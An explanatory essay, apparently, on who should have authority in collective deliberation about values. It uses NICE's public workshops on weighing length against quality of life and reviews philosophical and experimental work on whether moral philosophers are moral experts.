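# Who should have authority in collective deliberation about values, and how participants can be chosen

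## What is value deliberation, and what would authority over values be?

Value deliberation is reasoning together about what is worth wanting or protecting, rather than about how to get something everyone already wants. Government commissions on embryo research, hospital ethics committees and citizens' assemblies on assisted dying all do it. Much of the dispute about it in ethics and political philosophy concerns who gets to deliberate. If different members would have reached a different conclusion, whoever chose the members helped determine the conclusion, perhaps without meaning to. Do some people know enough about values to deserve a special say? If not, or if knowing more does not give a person the right to decide, who should take part?

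### Extra months or comfort

A health service with a fixed budget can pay for a drug that gives people with an incurable cancer a few more months, or it can spend the same money on pain relief and nursing. To choose, it needs some view of how much a month of life is worth against a month of comfort, and before that it has to decide whether to ask doctors, people with the disease, taxpayers or philosophers. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) faces this problem when it judges which treatments are worth their price. The National Health Service must by law fund the treatments NICE approves. In 2025 NICE commissioned a research agency to bring members of the public together and find out how much extra weight, if any, they would give to treatments for severe conditions.

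The health service needs to know some plain facts, such as how many months the drug adds and how ill it makes people. It also has questions about means, such as whether a hospice or a visiting nurse is better if the aim is to keep patients out of pain. The question of value is whether to give up two months of somebody's life to make the remaining ones bearable, and no trial could answer that. Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, similarly divides the premises of any deliberation into those that present an option as desirable and those that present it as feasible.

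Facts can still change what people think about values. When NICE approves a new treatment, the health service gets no new money and has to cut something else. Very few participants in NICE's workshops knew this at the start, and learning it changed many of their views about when severe illness should get priority.

How people value a state of health can determine which of two treatments is calculated to bring more benefit. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which multiply the time a person lives by a number for the quality of that life, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Suppose a patient has six months left in a state of health with quality *u*. A drug would add six more months in the same state, a gain of 0.5 × *u*. Good nursing would raise the quality of the six months he already has to 0.8, a gain of 0.5 × (0.8 − *u*). If *u* is 0.4,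 both options gain 0.2 QALYs. If *u* is 0.6, the drug gains 0.3 and the nursing 0.1, and if *u* is 0.2, these figures are reversed. The example is invented, but the method of calculation is NICE's. The result depends on *u*, which doctors can't measure with a scan. It has to come from people's judgments, so it may depend on which people are asked.

People can also have views about their own desires. A dying man may want every further week because he is frightened, and wish that he cared more about spending his time at home. Philosophers call this wish a second-order desire, meaning a desire to want something else. A questionnaire that asks what he wants will probably record the desire that comes from fear. A conversation may bring out the wish, though the other people in it may also talk him into a wish he merely thinks he ought to have. At a London workshop, one participant told a parent,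 whose son had a skin condition, that the experience brought both more empathy and more bias to the judgement. The parent could have wanted skin conditions to rank high and still have wanted to be impartial.

### Deliberating and counting

The usual source of *u* is a count of existing preferences. NICE's manuals require the numbers to come from a representative sample of the UK population. Interviewers use the time trade-off method, asking, for instance, how many years in full health a person would regard as equal to ten years in a poorer state. An answer of four gives that state a value of 0.4. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 102 states of health. NICE (2025) told its board that the researchers would question 1,200 members of the public. The older numbers rest on data from the 1990s, and NICE has conceded that they may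 no longer reflect the population, which has changed since then. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a notice from the ABPI, the drug makers' trade association.

A count of this kind reaches many people, and no confident talker can sway the rest. But it accepts every answer as given, even those based on a mistake about where the money comes from, and it doesn't show people's reasons. Deliberation can change the answers. The agency's recruiters found thirty people, of whom 23 completed all four workshops, ten hours in total. The participants questioned experts who disagreed with one another, played the part of a NICE committee, and argued. They came to value quality of life above length of life, and most of them opposed giving extra weight to drugs that prolong the lives of older people who are near death.

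Surveys and discussions can produce different results. NICE's report cites a 2024 study in which the Office of Health Economics found that the public would give priority to health gains at much lower levels of severity than NICE's rules require. Many of the workshop participants, after considering what the health service would have to give up, wanted NICE to use the extra weighting sparingly. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two exercises used different questions and 23 people cannot represent a country. Still, it makes it hard to treat a survey as a substitute for a discussion.

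Discussion can give people common standards for argument even when they don't reach agreement. Pettit's example is a group on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble and decide to form a human chain. They may disagree about whether the tallest person should go in front, but as they argue, they learn which considerations everyone accepts as relevant, and those become common standards for later arguments. Similarly, participants in the workshops never agreed on how much a patient's age should count, but they argued about it in shared terms, such as giving everyone a fair chance at a long and healthy life. Bargaining destroys this process. If the tall man will join the chain only if he gets the front place, he is setting a condition instead of giving the others a reason.

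Governments increasingly hold such discussions through mini-publics. A mini-public is a small group of ordinary citizens, usually chosen partly by lot, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. NICE's group closely resembled a mini-public, but its members were not chosen by lot. Recruiters filled quotas on a first-come, first-served basis and offered each person up to £375.

### Kinds of authority

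Someone who claims authority over the question of months and comfort could mean two different things. A theoretical authority gives people a reason to believe something because she knows better. *Authority* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a doctor's diagnosis. A practical authority gives people a reason to act and can bind them. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a duty to obey it even if they think 60 would be safe.

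The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, makes authority depend on its usefulness to the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- People must do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority's directives than if they do not (the normal justification thesis).
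- The directives must come from the authority's own attempt to weigh those same reasons (the dependence thesis).
- The matter must be one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself (the independence condition).

A directive that meets these conditions gives the subject a reason to comply and also a reason not to act on certain reasons of his own.

For facts and means, the conditions are often easy to meet. A patient does better with a pharmacist's dose than with his own guess, and he loses no dignity by not working it out himself. The independence condition is harder to meet for values. Raz held that autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world", since their projects and commitments partly settle what is valuable for them. If so, a patient who lets an expert decide how much comfort is worth to him may lose something even when the expert is right. *Darwall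 Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) examines the philosopher Stephen Darwall's objection to the whole account, which is that being useful to follow does not seem to give someone the standing to give orders. For example, a person might save better for retirement by treating a financial expert's instructions as binding, yet the expert gains no right to demand obedience.

Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, distinguishes three kinds of authority. An expert has content authority when others accept a claim simply because she made it. She has technical authority when they trust her skill in handling and assessing information. Governance authority belongs to whoever coordinates or decides, and its justification is that having a coordinator is better than having none, even if nobody is sure that the coordinator knows more. Dowding argues that bodies that advise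 or rule on ethics have governance authority, and that people mistake it for content authority. For example, a hospital ethics committee can stop a research project because its institution and the law have given it that job, whether or not its members know more than others about right and wrong.

In the health service, a statistician who estimates survival times has technical authority. NICE has governance authority within limits that the government sets. In December 2025, ten weeks after the last workshop, ministers announced that the price NICE would normally accept for one QALY would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. The participants had no governance authority, and only ten of the twenty who filled in the final questionnaire agreed that their input would make a difference to NICE's decisions. It is much harder to say whether anyone has content authority over the worth of a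 month of life, and the answer depends on whether moral expertise exists.

### Who chose the choosers?

NICE's rule is to ask a representative sample of the general public. Several workshop participants disagreed and thought the numbers should come from people who have the condition, particularly if it is rare. Each rule depends on a value judgement. Asking the public treats the matter as one for everybody who pays for the service or may one day need it, while asking patients gives more weight to first-hand experience of an illness. So the health service cannot settle its question about values by choosing the right people to ask, because it needs a view about values to choose them. If it convenes a second panel to pick the rule, someone must choose that panel, and the same problem arises for every further panel.

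Quotas raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The recruiters balanced the group by sex, age, ethnicity, income, disability and type of area, and made sure to include parents and carers. They did not balance it by religion, though religion might well affect how a person thinks about the end of life. These choices can affect the group's conclusions. Several participants with African or Caribbean family backgrounds already knew about sickle cell disease and argued for ranking it high, while others tended to assume at first that it was milder. Most of the group opposed extra weight for conditions that affect disadvantaged groups, but a few younger members from ethnic minorities strongly supported it. With a different mix of participants, the majority might have supported it too.

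Political philosophers know a version of this regress from the theory of consent. Suppose the chairman of a board proposes a meeting date and takes silence as agreement. In Lea Brilmayer's variation, a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal. The board's silence would not bind anyone, because he had no standing to propose anything, so consent seems to presuppose the authority it was meant to create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws on John Locke to reply that where no authority exists yet, anyone may make a proposal, and general agreement can then establish authority. That may work for people founding a community, but a health service already sits under a parliament, and tracing that parliament's authority back leads to earlier rules that also left people out. For example, British women first got the vote in 1918 from a parliament that only men had elected.

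Another reply is that patients are waiting and somebody must decide, so some rule is better than none. This is a good argument for having governance authority, but it doesn't show whether patients or the public should hold it.

Raz would put the stopping point inside each person, since on his account a person recognises an authority through his own judgement. For values, this may leave the authority with little to add. The philosopher David Enoch imagines a man who backs his country's wars when they break out and regrets it weeks later, while a colleague, Alon, sees from the first day that they are wrong. Dowding agrees that the man should follow Alon when the next war comes, but has the man point out that "the judge of his ability to judge is also mine", because the man's reason for trusting Alon is his own later verdict on the wars.

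Some rules are better than others, even though the regress rules out a neutral starting point. People who disagree about months and comfort may still agree that the drug's manufacturer should not choose the panel, and a rule that rests on widely shared values is easier to defend than one that assumes the answer in dispute. The choice of rule matters only when it changes the decision, as it would if patients and the public put *u* on opposite sides of 0.4. If patients put *u* at 0.2 and the public puts it at 0.3, nursing wins either way.

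### What "better" could mean

Who counts as a better deliberator depends on what values are, and philosophers have long disagreed about this. That makes it hard to solve the problem simply by choosing the better deliberators.

Moral realists hold that there are facts about what is valuable that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Kirby notes that Raz was a realist about reasons in this sense, holding that a person can have a reason to act without believing that he has it. For a realist, a better deliberator is someone who gets these facts right more often. This is the clearest meaning of "better deliberator", but perhaps the hardest to use. People can tell that an engineer is incompetent when her bridges fall down, but nobody has found a comparable test for a judgement about the worth of comfort. Dowding concludes that others can judge a moral expert only by the quality of the reasoning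 the expert presents.

Relativists hold that a value judgement is true only relative to the standards of some culture or person. On this view, better deliberators understand those standards well, apply them consistently and get the facts right. An outsider might describe a community's values accurately but could not correct the values themselves. A national health service serves people with different standards, so a relativist still has to say whose standards apply. Relativism also doesn't imply that everyone should have an equal say, because that is itself a value judgement, true by some standards and false by others.

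Constructivists take the correct values to be whatever people would settle on from a suitable standpoint or by a suitable procedure, with no further fact to discover. Some, following Kant, think that certain conclusions follow for any rational agent, while others, closer to Hume, think that the conclusions depend on what each person already cares about. On both views, a better deliberator is someone who meets the conditions of the procedure, such as being informed, consistent and impartial. On some versions of constructivism, who takes part also helps to determine which answer is correct, so choosing a panel may be more than a way of finding the answer. But someone has to specify the conditions, which brings back the regress. For example, a woman with incurable cancer is better informed than almost anyone about what a further month of it is like, but whether she also counts as impartial,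 and whether she needs to, depends on values that the procedure was supposed to supply.

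## Do moral philosophers know better than others what is valuable?

In 1982 the British government asked a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to chair its inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research, and Parliament later based the law on her committee's report. Philosophers still sit on hospital ethics committees and on bodies that regulate medicine. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) remarks that such appointments suggest philosophers have moral expertise. But a philosopher can have governance authority, in Dowding's sense, without knowing more than a nurse or a taxpayer about what a month of life is worth.

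### Two kinds of moral expert

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes two senses of "moral expert". A strong moral expert knows the correct moral view, or at least reliably believes it, and can reliably work out the important conclusions that follow from that view and the relevant facts. A weak moral expert knows several moral views that people think could be correct and can reliably work out what follows from each, but does not know which view is correct.

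The difference corresponds to the one logicians draw between valid and sound arguments. In a valid argument the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not the premises are true. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. Suppose a health service can spend a fixed sum on a patient with a severe disease, who would gain 0.2 QALYs, or on a patient with a mild disease, who would gain 0.3. Someone argues:

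1. The service should produce as much health as it can.
2. Treating the patient with the mild disease produces more health.
3. So the service should treat the patient with the mild disease.

A weak moral expert can confirm that the conclusion follows. She also knows rivals to the first premise, such as the view that a health gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. She can work out that this view changes the answer, so that the severely ill patient should get the money, if each unit of her gain counts for more than one and a half times as much as a unit of the other patient's. She may also notice consequences of the first premise that its supporters have not considered. For example, if two people need the same life-saving operation, and one has a disability that lowers the number for her quality of life, the premise implies that the service should save the other one.

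A strong moral expert could do all of this and would also know whether the first premise is true, so she could tell the health service which patient to treat. The weak expert can only tell it what accepting either premise would commit it to.

Both kinds of expertise come in degrees. On Mintz-Woo's account, a person has more weak expertise if she knows more of the candidate views, draws inferences better and can tell which inferences are new or important. She also needs facts, and few people have time to master those of many fields. A philosopher who did not know that NICE's approvals take money from other treatments would get the second premise wrong, however well she understood the first.

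### Training, theories and time

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case for philosophers' moral expertise in a short 1972 article, *Moral Experts*. He thought their training in argument helps them avoid bad inferences and spot other people's. Their knowledge of moral concepts and theories makes them less likely to be confused about what a moral claim commits them to. They can also think about moral questions full-time, while most people have to find time outside work. Singer concluded that someone with these advantages should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone without them.

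Mintz-Woo would drop time from this list. If two people get from the same starting points to the same conclusions, the slower one is not the greater expert, and a good cook works faster than a beginner. He argues that Singer confused what helps people acquire expertise with expertise itself. He seems right about what expertise is, but time may still be the most interesting item on the list for someone choosing a panel, because an organiser can give it to anybody. NICE paid its participants for ten hours. If much of the philosophers' advantage comes from having time to think, other people can acquire some of that advantage fairly cheaply.

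The training and the knowledge of theories are part of weak expertise, but Singer's conclusion is closer to strong expertise, which requires true moral premises as well as good inferences. Two philosophers with the same training can reason without error from different premises and recommend opposite things. Mintz-Woo notes that incompatible positions have similar levels of support among philosophers. If only one of these positions can be correct, many philosophers must hold a false one. A doctorate in moral philosophy is therefore poor evidence that its holder knows the moral truth, although some philosophers may know it.

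Archard agrees with the sceptics' conclusion but not with their usual arguments for it. He rejects four: that moral philosophers disagree too much, that nobody has a clear way to identify a moral expert, that there can be no expertise where there is no objectivity, and that ordinary people don't follow moral experts' advice. His own argument concerns common-sense morality, the basic moral precepts that ordinary people know and live by. He says that modern moral philosophers treat even a highly developed theory as ultimately resting on those precepts.

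In a well-known case, a surgeon could save five patients who need organs by killing one healthy person whose organs match. Some versions of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, seem to recommend the killing. Most people think it would be wrong, and philosophers take this reaction as evidence against those versions of the theory (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013, *Moral intuitions*). But people who have never read any philosophy react the same way. If the evidence for moral theories consists of judgements like this one, philosophers have no evidence that other people lack.

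The shared starting point does not rule out all expertise. A linguist's evidence is what English speakers say, but she can state the rules of English much better than most of them. Archard himself allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise, because only they can fully develop a set of moral judgements. He adds that, for the sake of autonomy and democracy, they should still not want other people to defer to them. Morality also differs from language in that whole societies can be wrong about it, as they have been about slavery, whereas English speakers could hardly all be wrong about English. A philosopher can show people in such a society that one part of their common-sense morality conflicts with another, and they may then correct themselves, provided they give up the right part.

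Niv (2021), in *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, objects to this compromise. On what Niv calls the dominant view, philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but are no better at judging what is right. Niv thinks this is inconsistent because, other things being equal, anyone who understands a problem better is also a better judge of it. Niv must be right about some mistakes. Someone who believes both that the health service should produce as much health as it can and that it should always treat the most severely ill first is wrong about at least one of these. A philosopher is more likely to notice the conflict, but noticing it is not enough for her to know which belief to abandon. Better understanding should at least make a person's judgements more consistent, whether or not it brings them closer to the truth.

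Niv also complains that the debate treats expertise as all or nothing. Psychologists find that experts perform well in some conditions and badly in others, so Niv would rather ask in which conditions philosophers' expertise works, which is partly a question for experiments.

### The credentials problem

In *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007), the philosopher Michael Cholbi asked how anyone else could identify strong moral experts, if they exist. Only non-experts need a moral expert's advice, but they don't know enough to tell whether the advice is correct, so they can't tell whether the person giving it is really an expert.

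A collapsed bridge gives a bad engineer away even to people who know no engineering. With values, the ordinary ways of checking an expert work badly:

- A record of good advice is useful only to someone who already knows which advice was good, as in Enoch's example of Alon and the wars.
- A degree shows that other philosophers approved of someone's work, and they are the people whose expertise is in question.
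- Agreement among the supposed experts would help, but they do not agree.
- The quality of an argument is easier to assess than its conclusion, but people can argue skilfully for false moral views as well as true ones.

Archard denies that this problem shows there are no moral experts, and an expert whom nobody recognises would indeed still be an expert. But she would be no help to a health service, which would have no reason to pick her over a confident fraud. Mintz-Woo takes Cholbi's argument as a reason to claim only weak expertise for philosophers. The credentials problem is much less serious for weak experts, because two people who disagree about utilitarianism can still check together what follows from it.

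Researchers can also catch some moral errors without knowing the right answers. If a person judges an act permissible on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, and nothing relevant has changed, at least one of the judgements is mistaken. The main experiments on philosophers look for this kind of inconsistency. They can give evidence against a claim to expertise, but consistent judgements would not prove it.

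### Trolleys and epidemics

The experiments grew out of a dispute about method. Psychologists had found that people's judgements about invented moral cases shift with things that should not matter, such as the order of the cases. Some philosophers replied that the subjects were mostly students and that trained philosophers would do better, an argument that became known as the expertise defence.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested it on professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. One pair of cases came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. In Push, he stops the trolley by pushing a heavy person in front of it. Each participant rated both cases, and the table gives the percentage who rated the two acts as morally equal.

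| Group | Read Switch first | Read Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who read Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch harshly too, while people who read Switch first more often judged the two cases differently. The order shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. The same was true for cases of moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl, and for cases comparing harmful acts with omissions, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer him one.

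The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. After presenting the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. This is a problem for Singer's argument, because it suggests that some philosophers used their knowledge of theory to justify verdicts that the order of the questions had helped to produce.

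There are several possible objections to this result. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years would presumably remember her usual answer, so perhaps the people whose answers shifted did not know the cases well or had never formed a settled view. Perhaps they answered carelessly. Or they may have learned something from the first case that gave them a good reason to judge the second one differently, although that seems unlikely for people who already know both cases. Eyesight is also subject to order effects, and nobody concludes that people should stop trusting their eyes. How much order effects matter depends on how large and how common they are.

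Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tried to create conditions in which expertise was more likely to show. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics. Everyone read Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. At the end, participants said whether they had already known the problems, whether they had held a stable opinion and whether they considered themselves experts on the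 subject.

The order effects appeared again. Across all participants, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as medium-sized. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations for Drop and 0.18 for Push, so order affected ratings of Switch much more than ratings of Push. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch equally, compared with 45% when Switch came second.

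Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable difference between philosophers and the others, though their samples were large enough that they would very likely have detected even a small one. On one measure the philosophers' shift was slightly smaller, but that may have been chance. The professors of ethics did no better. 26% of them rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. This difference could also have arisen by chance. Philosophers who said they had held stable opinions beforehand were no less affected by the order of the cases than the rest.

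The delay raised the median time spent on the first trolley case from 49 seconds to 98. Participants with the extra instructions became more likely to distinguish between the cases, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much.

Changes of wording had even larger effects. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease that would kill 800 people, and considered two programmes. One would save 200 people, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. For other participants, Schwitzgebel and Cushman described equivalent options by the number who would die, so the first programme was one in which 600 people would die. Counting only the first disaster each person read about, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% when they were described in terms of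 deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. If the philosophers in the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference in wording must account for the answers of almost half of them.

These answers could be defended as rational. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". The two descriptions would then not be equivalent, and it could make sense to take the gamble in one and avoid it in the other. But in that case the pattern should have been just as strong in the second disaster each participant read about, where the wording was the same as in the first, and it was weaker. Experts on framing effects should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

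The result about principles held up less well. This time philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at nearly the same rate in both orders, 59% and 62%. They did shift on another principle, whether it is worse to harm someone face to face. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming in this personal way was morally better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push, in which the harm involves a shove. So there is fairly strong evidence that irrelevant features of a case can alter philosophers' verdicts on particular cases, but mixed evidence that they can alter philosophers' principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that their main finding surprised them. They still suspect that people who have published a great deal on the trolley problem would not shift, but they have not found the level of expertise at which the effects disappear.

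### "You" or "Jim"

Tobia and colleagues studied a different source of error. They used a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a traveller called Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers to spare nineteen if Jim kills the twentieth. Some participants read the story about Jim, and others read it with "you" in his place. Almost any moral theory would give Jim and the reader the same obligations.

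Of 40 undergraduates, 19% thought that "you" had a duty to shoot, and 53% thought that Jim did. The 62 professional philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% thinking that "you" did and 9% that Jim did. In a second experiment, 49 philosophers read the switch version of the trolley problem, and 89% thought it permissible for "you" to throw the switch, compared with 64% for a man called John. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, had given the same case to undergraduates and found the reverse, with 65% thinking it permissible for "you" and 90% for John.

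The effect is probably not real, and merely reversing a bias would be an odd kind of expertise anyway. Only a few dozen philosophers read each version. Cova and colleagues repeated Nadelhoffer and Feltz's experiment in 2018 and did not get the same result. A later, larger experiment found no clear effect of "you" in either philosophers or laypeople. Even if the original results had held up, they would have been weak evidence about ethicists because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, their sample included philosophers from every part of the subject.

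The philosophers in the later experiment, reported in Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, all had a graduate degree in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics. Horvath and Wiegmann registered their analysis plan in advance. Every participant read the same five cases in the same order and rated their agreement with a moral claim about each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the five cases with wording that should raise agreement or wording that should lower it.

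- Focus concerned a man on a pier who could distract a shark from five swimmers, at the cost of a fisherman's life. The claim was that he should do it, "which will result in" either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed.
- Prospect was a version of the disease problem.
- Accounting drew on people's habit of treating equal gains or losses differently depending on how they group them in their minds.
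- Perspective tested the difference between "you" and another person.
- Decoy tested whether an extra option, which should make no difference, changes how people judge the others.

Across the five cases combined, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When Horvath and Wiegmann examined each case separately with a strict test, the wording affected philosophers only in Prospect and laypeople in both Focus and Prospect. On a looser test, it affected philosophers in three cases and laypeople in four.

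This is the best evidence so far that ethicists have some advantage, but it is not very secure. Schwitzgebel asked whether the philosophers' smaller effects in Focus and Prospect would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Wiegmann replied that only the Prospect result would, though he would still bet that the Focus result is real. Even a real advantage of this kind would be of limited use in choosing a panel. As Horvath and Wiegmann say, nobody can predict without an experiment which biases ethicists will resist, and the one they clearly failed to resist, in Prospect, is probably the most famous of the five.

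Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two models of expertise. On the master model, experts' immediate judgements are far better than laypeople's throughout their field, as a grandmaster's are in chess. On the immunity model, experts are only less prone to bias. Horvath concludes that this sort of expertise is largely a myth in philosophy. His case against the immunity model seems strong, at least for the biases that researchers have tested. The master model is harder to refute with these data. Ethicists and laypeople gave similar answers overall, which would count heavily against the ethicists if the correct answers were known. Since they aren't, both groups may have been mostly right.

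Nearly all these cases are about what someone should do in an emergency, but there is also evidence from a case about what makes a life good. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give a person any experiences she liked while she was connected to it. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and philosophers often treat this as one of the strongest objections to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is valuable in itself. Critics of the objection suspect that the refusals reflect biases, such as attachment to the life one already has, and its defenders have answered that expert philosophers are immune to these biases. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) reports experimental evidence that expert philosophers are susceptible to them too.

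### Steady judgements and good ones

A person can pass every test of this kind and still be wrong. Someone who always chooses the act that leaves the fewest people dead will give the same answer to Push whatever order the cases come in, and so will someone who never kills for any purpose, but they can't both be right. Tobia and colleagues accept that philosophers' judgements might be more accurate than other people's when no bias affects them, but they ask for evidence and see no obvious way to get it, because the methods philosophers favour for checking moral claims usually rely on moral intuitions.

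The group figures also don't show which philosophers were influenced. When the share who rate two cases equally goes from 54% to 73%, most of them may have given the answer they would have given anyway. An organiser could look for philosophers whose judgments are steady, but they would be hard to identify, because those who described their own opinions as stable shifted like the rest, and a person who resists one bias may give way to another.

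The setting is a bigger limitation. Participants read short stories alone on a screen and usually answered in a minute or two. They could not ask questions, and nobody argued with them. NICE's participants had four workshops, and a philosopher who writes about the value of life may work on one article for a year and then have to answer referees who think it is wrong. A 15-second delay allows far less reflection than either. Philosophers could still be as easily swayed as anyone in their first reactions but much better than most people at correcting them later. The experiments do give a reason not to ask a philosopher for a quick opinion in a meeting, as committees sometimes do.

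Some philosophers go further and deny that first reactions play much part in their work. Horvath defends this objection, which he credits mainly to Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen. They examined philosophical texts and concluded that philosophers argue for their verdicts on imaginary cases instead of appealing to intuition. If Deutsch and Cappelen are right, researchers interested in expertise should study how well philosophers argue.

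Some evidence does suggest that philosophers reason unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. They also cite the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than her comparison groups, which included schoolteachers. Philosophy may attract good reasoners instead of producing them. Mintz-Woo cites work by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, who reviewed earlier studies and found that those studies could not distinguish between the two explanations. Their own later study found that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning skills. Where the skill came from makes little difference when choosing a panel. These results are evidence only of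 weak expertise, because someone who reasons well from a premise about the value of health may still have picked the wrong premise.

### Do ethicists behave better?

Whether this matters depends on what moral expertise is. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024) examine accounts that define a moral expert as someone with superior moral knowledge, as a skilled agent, or as a mixture of the two. If expertise is mainly a skill in acting, ethicists' behaviour is direct evidence of whether they have it. Behaviour is also one of the few things non-experts can observe about a supposed expert, so a clear difference between ethicists and others would have helped with the credentials problem.

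Tobia and colleagues cite Schwitzgebel's finding that ethicists behave no more ethically than other people. They also cite a survey in which he and the philosopher Joshua Rust found that philosophers do not think ethicists behave substantially better than their colleagues. In a larger 2014 study, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked American professors about everyday moral questions and their own conduct, and checked some of the reports of conduct against direct evidence such as voting records. Ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, but about as likely as other philosophers to have eaten some at their last evening meal. When researchers repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better on most questions, although they did report eating less meat.

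Ethicists' behavior is weaker evidence about their knowledge than it may seem, because people often fail to do what they believe is right. A doctor who smokes may still be right about the dangers of smoking. The American figures on meat even suggest that reflection had changed ethicists' opinions but not what they ate. Still, these studies give little support to the idea that ethicists belong on a panel because they are better people.

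### Who counts as an expert?

Philosophers rate their own expertise more highly than the sceptical literature would suggest. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. They widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems. They were more divided on whether philosophers are also better at judging them, but most thought so, and they commonly saw the two abilities as going together, as Niv does.

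The survey is good evidence that philosophers have not given up on moral expertise, but poor evidence that they have any, since people in most professions probably think their training improves their judgement. The answers also varied with respondents' age and with whether they worked in moral philosophy. Respondents may have had different kinds of expertise in mind. An ethicist who has seen a student abandon a bad argument has good grounds for believing in weak expertise, but may not have asked herself whether she has the strong kind.

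Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, asked which characteristics laypeople consider essential in a moral expert, and found that they associate moral experts with a virtuous character. This fits the skilled-agent account better than Singer's, and people who chose experts by character would have no particular reason to choose ethicists. But character is easy to misjudge from a distance, and kind people can be wrong about what a health service should pay for.

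People may also judge expertise by how advice sounds. Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's newspaper column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measured only how expert the advice seemed to readers, who had no independent way of knowing which adviser was right.

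## Can psychology or sociology establish what people should want?

Readers of moral advice have no independent way to check it, but scientists can check one another's claims by repeating experiments and testing predictions. Psychologists can find out what people want, how they came to want it and what they later regret, and sociologists can find out which customs hold a society together. If findings like these showed what people should want, a health service could consult psychologists or sociologists and worry less about disagreements among philosophers.

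### From facts to values

The usual objection is Hume's Law, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that, under this law, no judgement about what ought to be follows from premises that state only what is. Suppose a survey found that most patients who had a last course of chemotherapy regretted it. It would not follow that the next patient should refuse. That conclusion needs another premise, perhaps that people should avoid what they are likely to regret, which the survey did not test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a related argument, that moral deliberation is essentially first-personal. A patient cannot work out what to do from a prediction of what patients like her usually do.

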